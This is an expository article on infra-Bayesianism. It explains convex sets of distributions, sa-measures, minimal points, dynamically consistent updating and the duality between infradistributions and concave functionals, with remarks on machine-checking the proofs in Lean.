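# Machine-checking the foundations of infra-Bayesianism: infradistributions and their duality with concave functionals

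## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what does it mean to machine-check it?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making under uncertainty. Its main departure from Bayesianism is that a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the learner judges each course of action by its worst expected result over the set. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed the theory and published it in a series of forum posts from 2020 onwards. Their more general notion of a belief, the infradistribution, is a set of pairs, each consisting of a measure and a number. The central theorem equates such sets with a class of concave functions. Machine-checking the theorem means rewriting its definitions and proof in a formal language so that a computer program can verify each inference.

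### Learning when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a weighting of hypotheses about its environment, and updates the weights as it makes observations. If the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, it has a "grain of truth" and the problem is realizable. In that case, the merging-of-opinions theorem, as stated in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025), guarantees that the learner's predictions come to match what actually happens, so long as it keeps to one policy. If the true environment has zero weight, the prior is misspecified and the theorem does not apply.

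Misspecification does not always do harm. In Gelb's examples, a learner believes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, so it predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. But suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven flips and gives another head a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are tails. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen flips are heads. The estimate swings between roughly one third and two thirds forever, and each stretch of error lasts longer than the one before.

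Kosoy argues that misspecification is the normal case because a learner has to work with its hypotheses, so they must take less computation than the learner itself, while the world contains the learner and much else. Other agents make misspecification harder to avoid. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy is in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself be in H. If Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's good reply may still fall outside it, and then Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out.

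A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that the complexity of single hypotheses matters so much. For example, one hypothesis might be that a function gives the size of a graph's largest clique, and another that it gives the size of the largest independent set. Both are hard to compute, but a learner that can choose its graphs can tell them apart by querying a single graph in which every vertex is connected to every other. The reply was that this is true but mostly immaterial, because it seems extremely implausible that a class broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe could still be feasible to specify and learn. That looks right for agents in the open world, though it is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem.

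Learning theory's standard answer to unrealizable problems is the agnostic guarantee, which promises only that a learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, with no assumptions about the environment. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this is not enough. In supervised learning, agnostic versions of easy problems are often computationally intractable. In reinforcement learning, where actions affect what the learner sees next, the agnostic problem usually requires infeasible amounts of data. Results about Bayesian inference tend to assume an ergodic environment, one that settles into a stationary pattern. Kosoy objected in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that everything interesting in the real world happens before the environment settles.

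An infra-Bayesian hypothesis need not describe the world completely. Kosoy's example in the interview is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no rule that the learner could compute. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this property probability one. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why a Bayesian could not average over that set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits the learner knows nothing about. An infra-Bayesian keeps the whole set instead. A prior can still assign weights to several such sets, and the value of a plan is then the weighted average of its worst-case values, one from each set. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

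Gelb describes a bet that shows the difference. An excellent predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-no questions, each with even odds, to put to the player, who may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, holds a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Under any such distribution, one of the two answers to the question he faces has probability at least 1/2, so the bet looks worth at least five cents to him. But Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick a question that he gets wrong. His true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose. Whatever answers she plans to give, her worst case is that same expected loss, so she declines.

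Her refusal depends on Omega predicting her answers. If she answered by flipping a coin that Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whatever the question, and the bet would be worth taking. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out by using deterministic policies throughout and treating any random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or insecure.

What the learner gets in return for its caution can be stated exactly in the simplest setting, the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and receives a reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, attaches to each arm x a set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows a class of candidates for h but not which is true. On each round an adversary picks any distribution P in h(x), and an outcome y drawn from P determines the reward r(x,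 y). An arm is worth

v(x) = the minimum, over P in h(x), of the expected value of r(x, y),

and V* is the largest v(x). The regret after T rounds is T·V* minus the expected total reward. For a class of problems resembling linear bandits, Kosoy's algorithm keeps regret to the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a special case with a learner that runs in polynomial time, and have shown that several small generalizations of it are NP-hard.

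Infra-Bayesianism still assumes a form of realizability, in that the true environment must lie inside one of the sets. This is a far weaker assumption than requiring it to equal one of the hypotheses, but wide sets give weak guarantees. For example, the set of all distributions always contains the true environment, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward.

### What was new in 2020, and what was not

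The topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* on the forum LessWrong dates the introductory post to 26 August 2020. According to Diffractor and Vanessa, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and filled out the proof sketches, a division of labour that matters to anyone checking the proofs.

The practice of representing beliefs as sets of distributions is much older than infra-Bayesianism, and such models have a long history according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Isaac Levi gave the name "credal set" to a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. According to *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the collaborative mathematics wiki nLab, infradistributions extend credal sets, which extend probability distributions. Kosoy told AXRP that she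 had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism.

In their 2020 posts, Kosoy and Appel call their first three theorems fairly elementary and suppose that someone has probably proved them in greater generality in convex analysis. They also point to a book by Shige Peng on nonlinear expectations, which they discovered after working out their own version. The contributions they claim as new are the link to reinforcement learning and the extra number attached to each measure. This number makes updating dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan chosen in advance still looks best after the observation arrives. But Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, as the theory's originators later acknowledged.

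Because the theorem is so close to standard convex analysis, its broad outline is unlikely to be wrong, and proof libraries may already contain some of what is needed to formalize it. Problems are more likely in the details, such as which topology a set is closed in or which functions a formula covers.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a theorem only when each step of its proof follows from the rules of a fixed logic. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in the assistant's language, often with the help of automatic search. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof. Only the kernel has to be trusted, so it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. Where a paper might write "clearly" or "a similar argument shows", a formal proof has to include the argument.

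Lean's kernel does not check whether definitions mean what their author intended. For example, the basic operation in infra-Bayesianism is an infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers. Kosoy explained to AXRP that an empty set of distributions represents an impossible event, and that the minimum over it is infinite. In Mathlib, Lean's community library, the infimum of an empty set of real numbers is 0, because every function must return a value of its declared type. A formalizer who copied the formula using real numbers as values would therefore give impossible events the worst score instead of the best. Lean would accept the definition, and every theorem then proved about it would be valid but describe the wrong function.

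The usual way to guard against a definition that doesn't match what was intended is to prove test cases alongside the main result, for instance that a set containing one distribution gives the ordinary expected value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, checked their software in this way, confirming that it reduces to Bayes' rule when all uncertainty is of the ordinary sort. Such tests make a mismatch less likely, but a person still has to read the definitions.

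A library such as Mathlib stores definitions and proved theorems for others to build on. A written proof can cite the Hahn–Banach theorem in a phrase, and one of the published infra-Bayesian proofs takes it from Wikipedia. A formal proof has to apply a particular formal version of the theorem and show that every hypothesis of that version holds. If the library has no suitable version, the formalizer must prove one first, and filling such gaps can take more work than formalizing the new mathematics.

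These foundations are a good candidate for machine-checking because of how they were published. The proofs appeared as web pages, and the main one opens with a warning about dense notation, "logical leaps" and a relative lack of editing. Some problems were fixed later. For example, the basic post originally defined convergence by a particular distance between measures, but that definition was deleted when weak convergence turned out to be the right concept. When a reader had trouble with an unusual sign convention, Appel agreed that it should change but left it in place, noting that the proof pages were extremely slow to edit. An editorial note on the introduction now describes the notation as obsolete and directs newcomers to Gelb's posts.

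People have begun to build software on these results. Aryal and colleagues store a belief as a finite list of its extreme minimal points, roughly the members that cannot be lowered. They cite Appel's 2020 work for the claim that only these points affect the expected values. An error in such a claim would become an error in the software.

### The mathematics used throughout

The set X of possible outcomes is a **compact metric space**. It is a metric space because any two points have a distance, and it is compact if every sequence of points in X has a subsequence that converges to a point of X. The interval [0,1] is compact, but removing 0 makes it non-compact, because every subsequence of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to the missing point. The space of infinite bit strings is compact when two strings are close if they first differ at a late position. In any sequence of strings, infinitely many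 terms share a first bit, infinitely many of those share a second bit, and so on, and these shared bits form the limit of a subsequence. This example matters because an infinite bit string can record an agent's whole history.

**Continuous functions.** C(X) is the space of continuous functions from X to the real numbers. The distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values at the same point, so on [0,1] the functions x and x² are 1/4 apart, which is the gap at x = 1/2. If X has only two points, a function is a pair of numbers and C(X) is the plane. Because X is compact, each function in C(X) has a maximum and a minimum, and rescaling brings its values into [0,1]. Functions with values in [0,1] serve as utilities.

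A measure spreads non-negative mass over X, and a **signed measure** may also spread negative mass. The point mass at x, written δₓ, puts mass 1 at x and none elsewhere. On X = {0, 1}, the signed measure m = 2δ₀ − 0.5δ₁ has positive part 2δ₀ and negative mass N(m) = 0.5. A probability distribution is a measure with total mass 1.

**Integration as a linear functional.** A functional assigns a number to each function. Every finite signed measure m defines one by integration, written m(f). In the example, m(f) = 2f(0) − 0.5f(1). This functional is linear, meaning m(af + cg) = a·m(f) + c·m(g) for all numbers a and c. By the Riesz representation theorem, if X is a compact metric space, every continuous linear functional on C(X) comes from exactly one finite signed measure. Finite signed measures on X and continuous linear functionals on C(X) are therefore two descriptions of the same objects.

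Worst-case expectation is not linear. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy suggested picturing a belief about a single yes-no event as an interval of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.45. Let f equal 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let g equal 1 − f. The lowest expected value of f is 0.3 and that of g is 0.55. These add up to 0.85, even though f + g always equals 1. The worst-case functional h is instead concave, which means that hedging between two functions guarantees at least the weighted average of their separate worst-case values: h(pf + (1−p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(g) for every p between 0 and 1.

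A set is **convex** if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The interval of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45 is convex. The set of probabilities that are at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 is not, because it contains 1/4 and 3/4 but not their midpoint, 1/2. A **convex cone** is a set closed under addition and under multiplication by non-negative numbers. An example is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are at least 0, which is also the set of measures on a two-point space.

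The duality theorem relies on the fact that a closed convex set can be separated from any point outside it. In the plane, for example, a line can always pass between a closed disc and a point outside it. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends this to infinite-dimensional spaces under suitable conditions, with a continuous linear functional in place of the line. A closed convex set is therefore determined by the lowest value that each such functional takes on it, and worst-case expectations are lowest values of this kind.

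**The weak topology.** Whether a set of measures is closed, or a function of measures is continuous, depends on the topology chosen. The weak topology is the coarsest one that makes the map m ↦ m(f) continuous for every bounded continuous f, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. A sequence mₙ therefore converges to m exactly when mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every such f, although for unrestricted signed measures, sequences alone are not enough to describe the topology. For example, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at 1, because their integrals f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … tend to f(1) when f is continuous. They do not converge in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The event "exactly 1" has probability 0 under every member of the sequence and probability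 1 under the limit, so the distance is always 1.

The choice of topology affects which beliefs count as different. Let A be the set of all distributions on [0,1] that give probability 0 to the point 1. A is convex and closed in total variation, but it is not weakly closed, since it contains the point masses just described and not their limit. For any continuous f, the infimum of the expected value over A is the minimum of f, because points just below 1 give values arbitrarily close to f(1). The infimum over the set of all distributions on [0,1] is also the minimum of f. Two different convex sets therefore give the same functional, so the correspondence is not one-to-one unless the definition requires sets to be closed in the weak topology.

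## What exactly is an infradistribution?

An infradistribution over X is a nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set of sa-measures. Its minimal points must be a-measures, and its expectation functional must be uniformly continuous and take the values 0 and 1 at the constant functions 0 and 1. The first four conditions single out one standard set among the many that give the same expectations, and the others restrict which beliefs count as infradistributions.

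### Measures paired with numbers

An **a-measure** (short for affine measure) is a pair (m, b), where m is a finite non-negative measure on X and b ≥ 0. It assigns the value m(f) + b to a continuous function f with values in [0,1]. If m has total mass λ > 0, then m = λμ for some probability distribution μ. Aryal and colleagues interpret μ as ordinary chance, λ as the weight of μ, and b as value the agent carries over from possibilities its observations have ruled out.

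An **sa-measure** is a pair (m, b) where m may be a signed measure and b is at least the negative mass N(m). The signed measure 2δ₀ − 0.5δ₁ has negative mass 0.5, so it forms an sa-measure with b = 0.5 but not with b = 0.4. Kosoy and Appel write the condition as b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0 because they count the negative part of m as a negative quantity.

The condition is equivalent to requiring m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every continuous f with values in [0,1]. This is because taking f close to 1 where m is negative and close to 0 elsewhere brings m(f) arbitrarily close to −N(m), and no f brings it lower. The sa-measures are therefore exactly the pairs that never reduce another pair's value when added to it. All of them are generated by two kinds of change, adding mass at a point, and removing mass at a point while adding the same amount to b. The second cannot reduce the value because f is at most 1.

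For a nonempty set B of sa-measures, the expectation functional is

h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in B.

### Why a measure alone is not enough

Suppose an agent thinks the outcome will be a, b or c, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) or some mixture of the two. (The outcome b is unrelated to the number b.) The agent must choose between a gamble and a sure payment. Both are worth 0.5 if the outcome is c. Otherwise, the gamble pays 0.6 on a and nothing on b, while the sure payment is 0.35 on either.

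Before any observation, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 under the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.42 under (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so its worst case is 0.40. The sure payment is worth 0.38 and 0.44, so its worst case is 0.38, and the agent plans to gamble.

Now the agent learns that the outcome is not c. The obvious update, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution, gives (5/8, 3/8) and (1/2, 1/2). In the worst case, the gamble is then worth 0.30 and the sure payment 0.35, so the agent abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for this observation. The agent also switches if the measures are left unnormalized, as (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2), because the worst-case values become 0.12 for the gamble and 0.14 for the sure payment.

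The trouble comes from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Under this distribution, 0.30 of the gamble's 0.42 came from outcome c. Once that contribution disappears, the distribution looks like the worst case whatever the agent does. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the contribution by moving it into the number b. Outcome c had probability 0.2 or 0.6 and was worth 0.5, so the pairs become

(0.5, 0.3; 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2; 0.3),

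with b written after the semicolon. The worst cases are 0.40 and 0.38 again. Under these pairs h(0) = 0.1 and h(1) = 0.7. To bring these values to 0 and 1, subtract 0.1 from each number b and divide everything by 0.6:

(5/6, 1/2; 0) and (1/3, 1/3; 1/3).

| Worst-case value | Gamble | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| After Bayes' rule on each distribution | 0.30 | 0.35 |
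| After removing c, without the number b | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| After the infra-Bayesian update | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The two measures have masses 4/3 and 2/3, so neither is a probability distribution. No set of probability distributions could replace these pairs, because a sure payment of 1/2 has expected value 1/2 under every distribution, but both pairs give it 2/3. Allowing measures of any mass would not be enough if b were always 0, because halving a payment would halve its value under every measure. If a sure payment of 1 had worst-case value 1, a sure payment of 1/2 would still have worst-case value 1/2.

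### The largest set with the same expectations

Many sets have the same expectation functional h. Since only the expectations affect what an agent does, it makes sense to choose one set from each class of equivalent sets. Kosoy and Appel choose the largest, which they get by adding everything that can be added without changing h.

The set must be nonempty, because the infimum over the empty set is infinite and cannot be normalized. It must also be **closed** in the weak topology. Adding limit points does not change any expectation, because m(f) + b depends continuously on (m, b). It only turns some infima into minima.

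Similarly, requiring the set to be **convex** doesn't change the worst-case values. The value of a mixture of two pairs is the weighted average of their values, so it is never below the lower one. In the example, the two distributions alone give the same worst cases as the segment between them. An infradistribution therefore represents "one of these two distributions is right" and "some mixture of them is right" in the same way.

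The **upper completion** of B is the set of all sums of a point of B and an sa-measure. It contains B, since (0, 0) is an sa-measure. A set is upper-complete if it equals its upper completion. The added points never lower an infimum, because sa-measures have non-negative values.

If B is closed and convex, its upper completion also contains every pair (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f. Suppose some such pair were missing. The Hahn–Banach theorem would give a continuous linear functional with a strictly lower value at that pair than anywhere on the upper completion. This functional could not be negative on any sa-measure, because adding large multiples of that sa-measure would make its values on the set arbitrarily low. It would then have to be a positive multiple of (m, b) ↦ m(f) + b for some f with values in [0,1], which contradicts the assumption about the pair. The upper completion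 is therefore the largest set with the same expectations as B.

This is the reason for allowing signed measures. Suppose that outcome c had been worth 1 in the example instead of 0.5. After the update and normalization, the two pairs would be (5/8, 3/8; 0) and (1/4, 1/4; 1/2). If a payment is x on outcome a and y on outcome b, the value under (1/4, 1/4; 1/2) exceeds the value under (5/8, 3/8; 0) by

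1/2 − 3x/8 − y/8,

which is never negative when x and y are at most 1. The pair (1/4, 1/4; 1/2) therefore has no effect on h, and a canonical set has to treat it as redundant. But the difference between the two pairs is (−3/8, −1/8; 1/2), which removes mass. If upper completion could add only a-measures, the set containing just (5/8, 3/8; 0) and the set containing both pairs would have different completions but identical expectations. The difference is an sa-measure, since its negative mass is exactly 1/2, so adding sa-measures gives both sets the same completion.

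What to add depends on the range of f. If f could take any non-negative value, removing mass might lower the expectation by more than b raises it, and only a-measures would be safe to add. Appel recalls that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which version to use.

### Minimal points

Upper completion makes a set very large, but nearly all of it is irrelevant to the expectations. One pair lies above another if subtracting the second from the first leaves an sa-measure. A **minimal point** of B is a point that lies above no other point of B.

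Both pairs in the running example are minimal. Subtracting (1/3, 1/3; 1/3) from (5/6, 1/2; 0) gives (1/2, 1/6; −1/3), whose number, −1/3, is negative. Subtracting in the other order gives (−1/2, −1/6; 1/3), whose negative mass, 2/3, is greater than its number, 1/3. Any two points on the segment joining the pairs differ by a multiple of one of these differences, so the minimal points of the updated belief are exactly the points on that segment.

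Infinite spaces need a theorem: *every nonempty closed set B of sa-measures has a minimal point, and every point of B lies above one*.

The proof begins with a compactness argument. Suppose a point (m, b) of B is the sum of a point (m′, b′) of B and an sa-measure (m\*, b\*). Then b′ and b\* are at least 0 and add up to b. Each is at least the negative mass of its own measure, so the two negative masses together are at most b. The total mass of m is the sum of the two positive masses minus the sum of the two negative ones, so the positive masses together are at most m(1) + b. The points (m′, b′) of B below (m, b) therefore have bounded mass and bounded b′. They also form a closed set, so this set is compact in the weak topology.

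Kosoy and Appel finish with Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. By this lemma, a partially ordered set has a minimal element if every chain (a subset in which any two elements are comparable) has a lower bound. "Lies above" is a partial order. In particular, two different points cannot each lie above the other, because their difference would be an sa-measure whose negative is also an sa-measure. It would then have value 0 at every f, which only (0, 0) does. For each point in a chain, the points of B that lie below it form a compact set. Any finite number of these sets share a point, namely the lowest of the chain points involved. By compactness, all of them share a point, which is a lower bound for the chain. So, by Zorn's lemma, there is a minimal point below any given point.

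Kosoy and Appel wondered whether one could avoid the full axiom of choice by using the separability of the spaces involved, meaning that each has a countable dense subset. A shorter argument avoids Zorn's lemma. Among the points (m′, b′) of B below (m, b), choose one with the lowest value at the constant function 1/2, which is m′(1)/2 + b′. Such a point exists because the value is continuous and the set of these points is compact. Every nonzero sa-measure has a strictly positive value at 1/2. Its number b is at least its negative mass, so the value is at least half the sum of its positive and negative masses, and if both masses are zero the value is b itself. If the chosen point were another point of B plus a nonzero sa-measure, that other point would also lie below (m, b) and would have a lower value, which is impossible. The chosen point is therefore minimal. In a formal proof, this replaces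 an argument about chains with the fact that a continuous function has a minimum on a nonempty compact set.

So h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over the minimal points alone, since every other point lies above a minimal point and has a value of m(f) + b at least as large. The minimal points also determine an upper-complete set, because adding every sa-measure to each of them recovers the whole set.

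### Conditions that restrict the beliefs

Some expectation functionals violate the remaining conditions, so each condition restricts which beliefs are allowed, not just how they are represented.

**Minimal points must be a-measures.** An infradistribution contains many points whose measures take negative values, but none of these points may be minimal. Consider the upper completion of the single pair (2δ₀ − 0.5δ₁, 0.5). Its only minimal point is that pair, and its expectation functional is h(f) = 2f(0) − 0.5f(1) + 0.5, so raising f(1) lowers h(f). Normalization also fails. Since h(0) = 0.5 and h(1) = 2, we subtract 0.5 and divide by 1.5, which gives (4/3 δ₀ − 1/3 δ₁, 0), and this is not an sa-measure. The condition excludes such cases, and under the duality theorem it corresponds to h being monotone.

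**Boundedness comes in two strengths.** The strong form requires a common bound λ₀ on the masses of the minimal points, and an infradistribution that satisfies it is called bounded. In the running example the best bound is 4/3. When the minimal points are a-measures, bounding their masses also bounds their numbers. To see this, fix a minimal point (m, b) and suppose that another minimal point (m′, b′) had b′ > b + λ₀. Then

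(m′, b′) = (m, b) + (−m, λ₀) + (m′, b′ − b − λ₀).

The last two terms are sa-measures and the last is not zero, so (m′, b′) would not be minimal. The strong form is therefore equivalent to the minimal points lying inside some compact set, which is convenient in later proofs.

The definition of an infradistribution requires only the weak form, that h is uniformly continuous. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that changing f by at most δ everywhere changes h(f) by at most ε. The weak form admits more beliefs. For example, if X is a single point, a function on X is a number t between 0 and 1, and h(t) = √t is the expectation functional of an infradistribution. Its minimal points are the pairs (λ, b) with λb = 1/4 and λ ≥ 1/2, so their masses have no upper bound, which matches the infinite slope of √t at 0. Kosoy and Appel prefer the weak form for the general definition because a uniform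 limit of uniformly continuous functionals is also uniformly continuous, whereas a uniform limit of functionals with bounded slope can have unbounded slope.

Uniform continuity can still fail. Let X = [0,1] and take the closed convex hull of the a-measures (nδ_{1/n}, 0) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, then its upper completion. The resulting set satisfies every other condition, and its functional is h(f) = inf_n n·f(1/n). For f(x) = x, h(f) = 1, since n × 1/n = 1 for every n. Replacing f with max(x − 1/n, 0) lowers it by at most 1/n but makes it vanish at 1/n, so h drops from 1 to 0. Since n can be as large as we like, an arbitrarily small change in f can cause this drop.

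**Normalization** requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, as for a probability distribution. This means that, among the minimal points, b must come arbitrarily close to 0 and the smallest value of m(1) + b must be 1. In the running example, (5/6, 1/2; 0) has b = 0 and (1/3, 1/3; 1/3) has m(1) + b = 1. But b need not reach 0. In the square-root example, it is always positive and approaches 0 only as the mass goes to infinity.

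A set that satisfies every condition except normalization is an inframeasure. To normalize it, replace each of its pairs by

(m, b) ↦ (m, b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)).

Subtracting h(0) is the most one can take from b without making it negative at some minimal point.

### The general update rule

The rule represents an observation as a continuous function L from X to [0,1], where L(x) is the probability that the outcome x would have produced the observation. For an event, L is 1 on the event and 0 outside it. Requiring L to be continuous can limit which events are allowed. When X is the interval [0,1], the only ones are the whole interval and the empty set. Every event is allowed when X is finite. If X is the space of infinite bit strings, the observation can be any finite opening sequence, because strings that are close enough together have the same opening bits.

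The rule also needs a continuous function g with values in [0,1], which gives the value of each outcome in the case where the observation does not occur. The update first maps each pair by

(m, b) ↦ (L·m, b + m((1 − L)g)),

where L·m is m scaled by L at each point. This keeps the mass that is compatible with the observation and turns the value of the rest into a contribution to b. Next come normalization and upper completion. An infradistribution that is not bounded may also need its closure taken. The new set describes a belief over the region where L is positive, together with its limit points. In the example, c drops out of the space.

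In terms of expectations, the updated functional is

h′(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

The function Lf + (1 − L)g is the complete plan, which pays f if the observation occurs and g otherwise. Since h′(f) is the worst-case value of this plan minus a constant, divided by a positive constant, the agent ranks its options after the observation as it did before. This proves dynamic consistency, provided g is the value the plan would really have delivered. If g stays the same, updating on L₁ and then on L₂ gives the same belief as updating once on L₁L₂.

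For a single probability distribution μ, g cancels and the formula reduces to μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. For a set of distributions, g does not cancel, as the example shows. If c is worth 0, the pairs after the first step are (0.5, 0.3; 0) and (0.2, 0.2; 0). The first pair lies above the second, so the updated belief is the distribution (1/2, 1/2), which is what Bayes' rule gives for (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). If c is worth 1, only (5/8, 3/8; 0) remains minimal, and this comes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The updated belief therefore depends more on the distributions that made the observation unlikely when g is low, and more on those that made it likely when g is high. Kosoy and Appel think that g = 1 is more sensible for an agent that does not care what would have happened otherwise.

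The first step of the update is linear, so it maps segments to segments and therefore creates no new corners. This is why Aryal and colleagues need to update only the extreme minimal points their software stores. The update can still make an existing corner redundant, as in the case where c is worth 0.

The divisor in the formula for h′ plays the role of the observation's probability. For a single distribution μ, it is μ(L). In the example, it is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 when c is worth 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively, and the two distributions give the event {a, b} probabilities 0.4 and 0.8. When several hypotheses have prior weights, the combined infradistribution consists of all weighted averages that use one point from each hypothesis. (Without weights, Aryal and colleagues take the union of the sets, so the worst case determines which hypothesis applies.) After an observation, each hypothesis's new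 weight is proportional to its old weight times its divisor. If the running example with c worth 0.5 and the uniform distribution on {a, b, c} start with equal weights, their divisors are 0.6 and 2/3, so their new weights are 9/19 and 10/19.

Normalization fails when h(1) = h(0) after the first step, because the divisor is then zero. This happens exactly when the only minimal point at that stage has the form (0, b). If (0, b) is the only minimal point, every f gets the same value b, so h(1) = h(0). Conversely, by compactness, some minimal point (m, b) attains the lowest value of m(1) + b, which is h(1). If h(1) = h(0), this value cannot exceed b, so m = 0 and b is the lowest constant term of any a-measure in the set. Every other a-measure in the set then lies above (0, b), and nothing the agent does can improve on the guaranteed value b.

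An update can succeed even if some distribution in the set gives the observation probability zero. Suppose the set in the example also contains (0, 0, 1), under which c is certain. If c is worth 0, this distribution becomes (0, 0; 0), all the other pairs lie above it, and normalization fails. If c is worth 0.5, it becomes (0, 0; 0.5). Then h(0) = 0.1 and h(1) = 0.5, so the update succeeds. When the update fails for one hypothesis in a weighted combination, that hypothesis gets a new weight of zero and the agent continues with the others.

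### Crisp infradistributions

Pairing each distribution in a nonempty closed convex set (a credal set) with the number 0 and taking the upper completion gives a crisp infradistribution, for which h(f) is the lowest expected value of f over the credal set. All the conditions hold automatically. Every minimal point has mass 1, and changing f by at most ε changes each expected value by at most ε, so h is uniformly continuous. Each distribution in the credal set is minimal because the difference between two different distributions has some negative mass, and 0 is too small to offset it. If the credal set has only one member, h is linear and the infradistribution represents an ordinary probability distribution.

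Crisp infradistributions are the ones for which

h(s + tf) = s + t·h(f)

whenever s and t are non-negative constants and both f and s + tf have values in [0,1]. Changing the unit of payment or adding a fixed bonus then changes the worst case in the same way. The running example satisfies this equation before the update but not after it, when a sure payment of 1/2 has the value 2/3.

Choosing g = 0 keeps every number b at 0, but it does not always keep the belief crisp. If the distributions are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and c is worth 0, updating on {a, b} gives (1, 0.2; 0) and (0.4, 0.6; 0). Neither lies above the other, so both are minimal, and their masses are 1.2 and 1, so the updated belief is not crisp.

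## What does the duality theorem say, and how is it proved?

According to the duality theorem, an infradistribution and its expectation functional determine each other, and a functional arises in this way exactly when it has a short list of properties. Let C(X,[0,1]) be the set of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. Kosoy and Appel state the theorem in two parts.

Their Theorem 4 goes from sets to functionals. If H is an infradistribution, its expectation functional h is concave, monotone and uniformly continuous on C(X,[0,1]), with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Monotone means h(f) ≤ h(g) whenever f ≤ g at every point of X. If H is bounded, h is also Lipschitz, which means that, for some constant λ₀, changing f by at most ε everywhere changes h(f) by at most λ₀ε.

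Theorem 5 goes from functionals to sets. If h has the properties just listed, then

H = {(m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f in C(X,[0,1])}

is an infradistribution, and it is bounded if h is Lipschitz. The two constructions undo each other. Passing from a set to its functional and back returns the same set, and passing from a functional to its set and back returns the same functional.

| Condition on the set H | Property of the functional h |
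|---|---|
| Closed and convex | Concave |
| Upper-complete | The infimum is −∞ if f takes a value outside [0,1] |
| Every minimal point is an a-measure | Monotone |
| Every minimal point has mass at most λ₀ | Lipschitz with constant λ₀ |
| Among minimal points, b comes arbitrarily close to 0 and the smallest m(1) + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |

The definition of an infradistribution already states uniform continuity as a property of h, so it needs no translation. A probability distribution satisfies every condition in the right-hand column with λ₀ = 1, and its functional is linear. Replacing "linear" with "concave" and relaxing the Lipschitz condition to uniform continuity gives the infradistributions.

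Since a belief can be described as either a set or a functional, one can use whichever is easier for the task. For example, a continuous map g from X to another compact metric space Y turns a belief about X into a belief about Y, called the pushforward. If the original belief has functional h, the pushforward's functional sends f to h(f∘g), where f∘g means applying g and then f. Averaging several functionals hᵢ with weights wᵢ and then pushing forward gives the sum of wᵢhᵢ(f∘g). Pushing each one forward before averaging gives the same sum, so the order doesn't matter. Proving this with sets would require forming all the mixtures of points, taking upper completions and comparing the results.

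### The running example as a function

The updated belief from the previous section has two outcomes, a and b, and the pairs (5/6, 1/2; 0) and (1/3, 1/3; 1/3). Write f = (x, y) for the function with f(a) = x and f(b) = y. Then

h(x, y) = min(5x/6 + y/2, (x + y + 1)/3).

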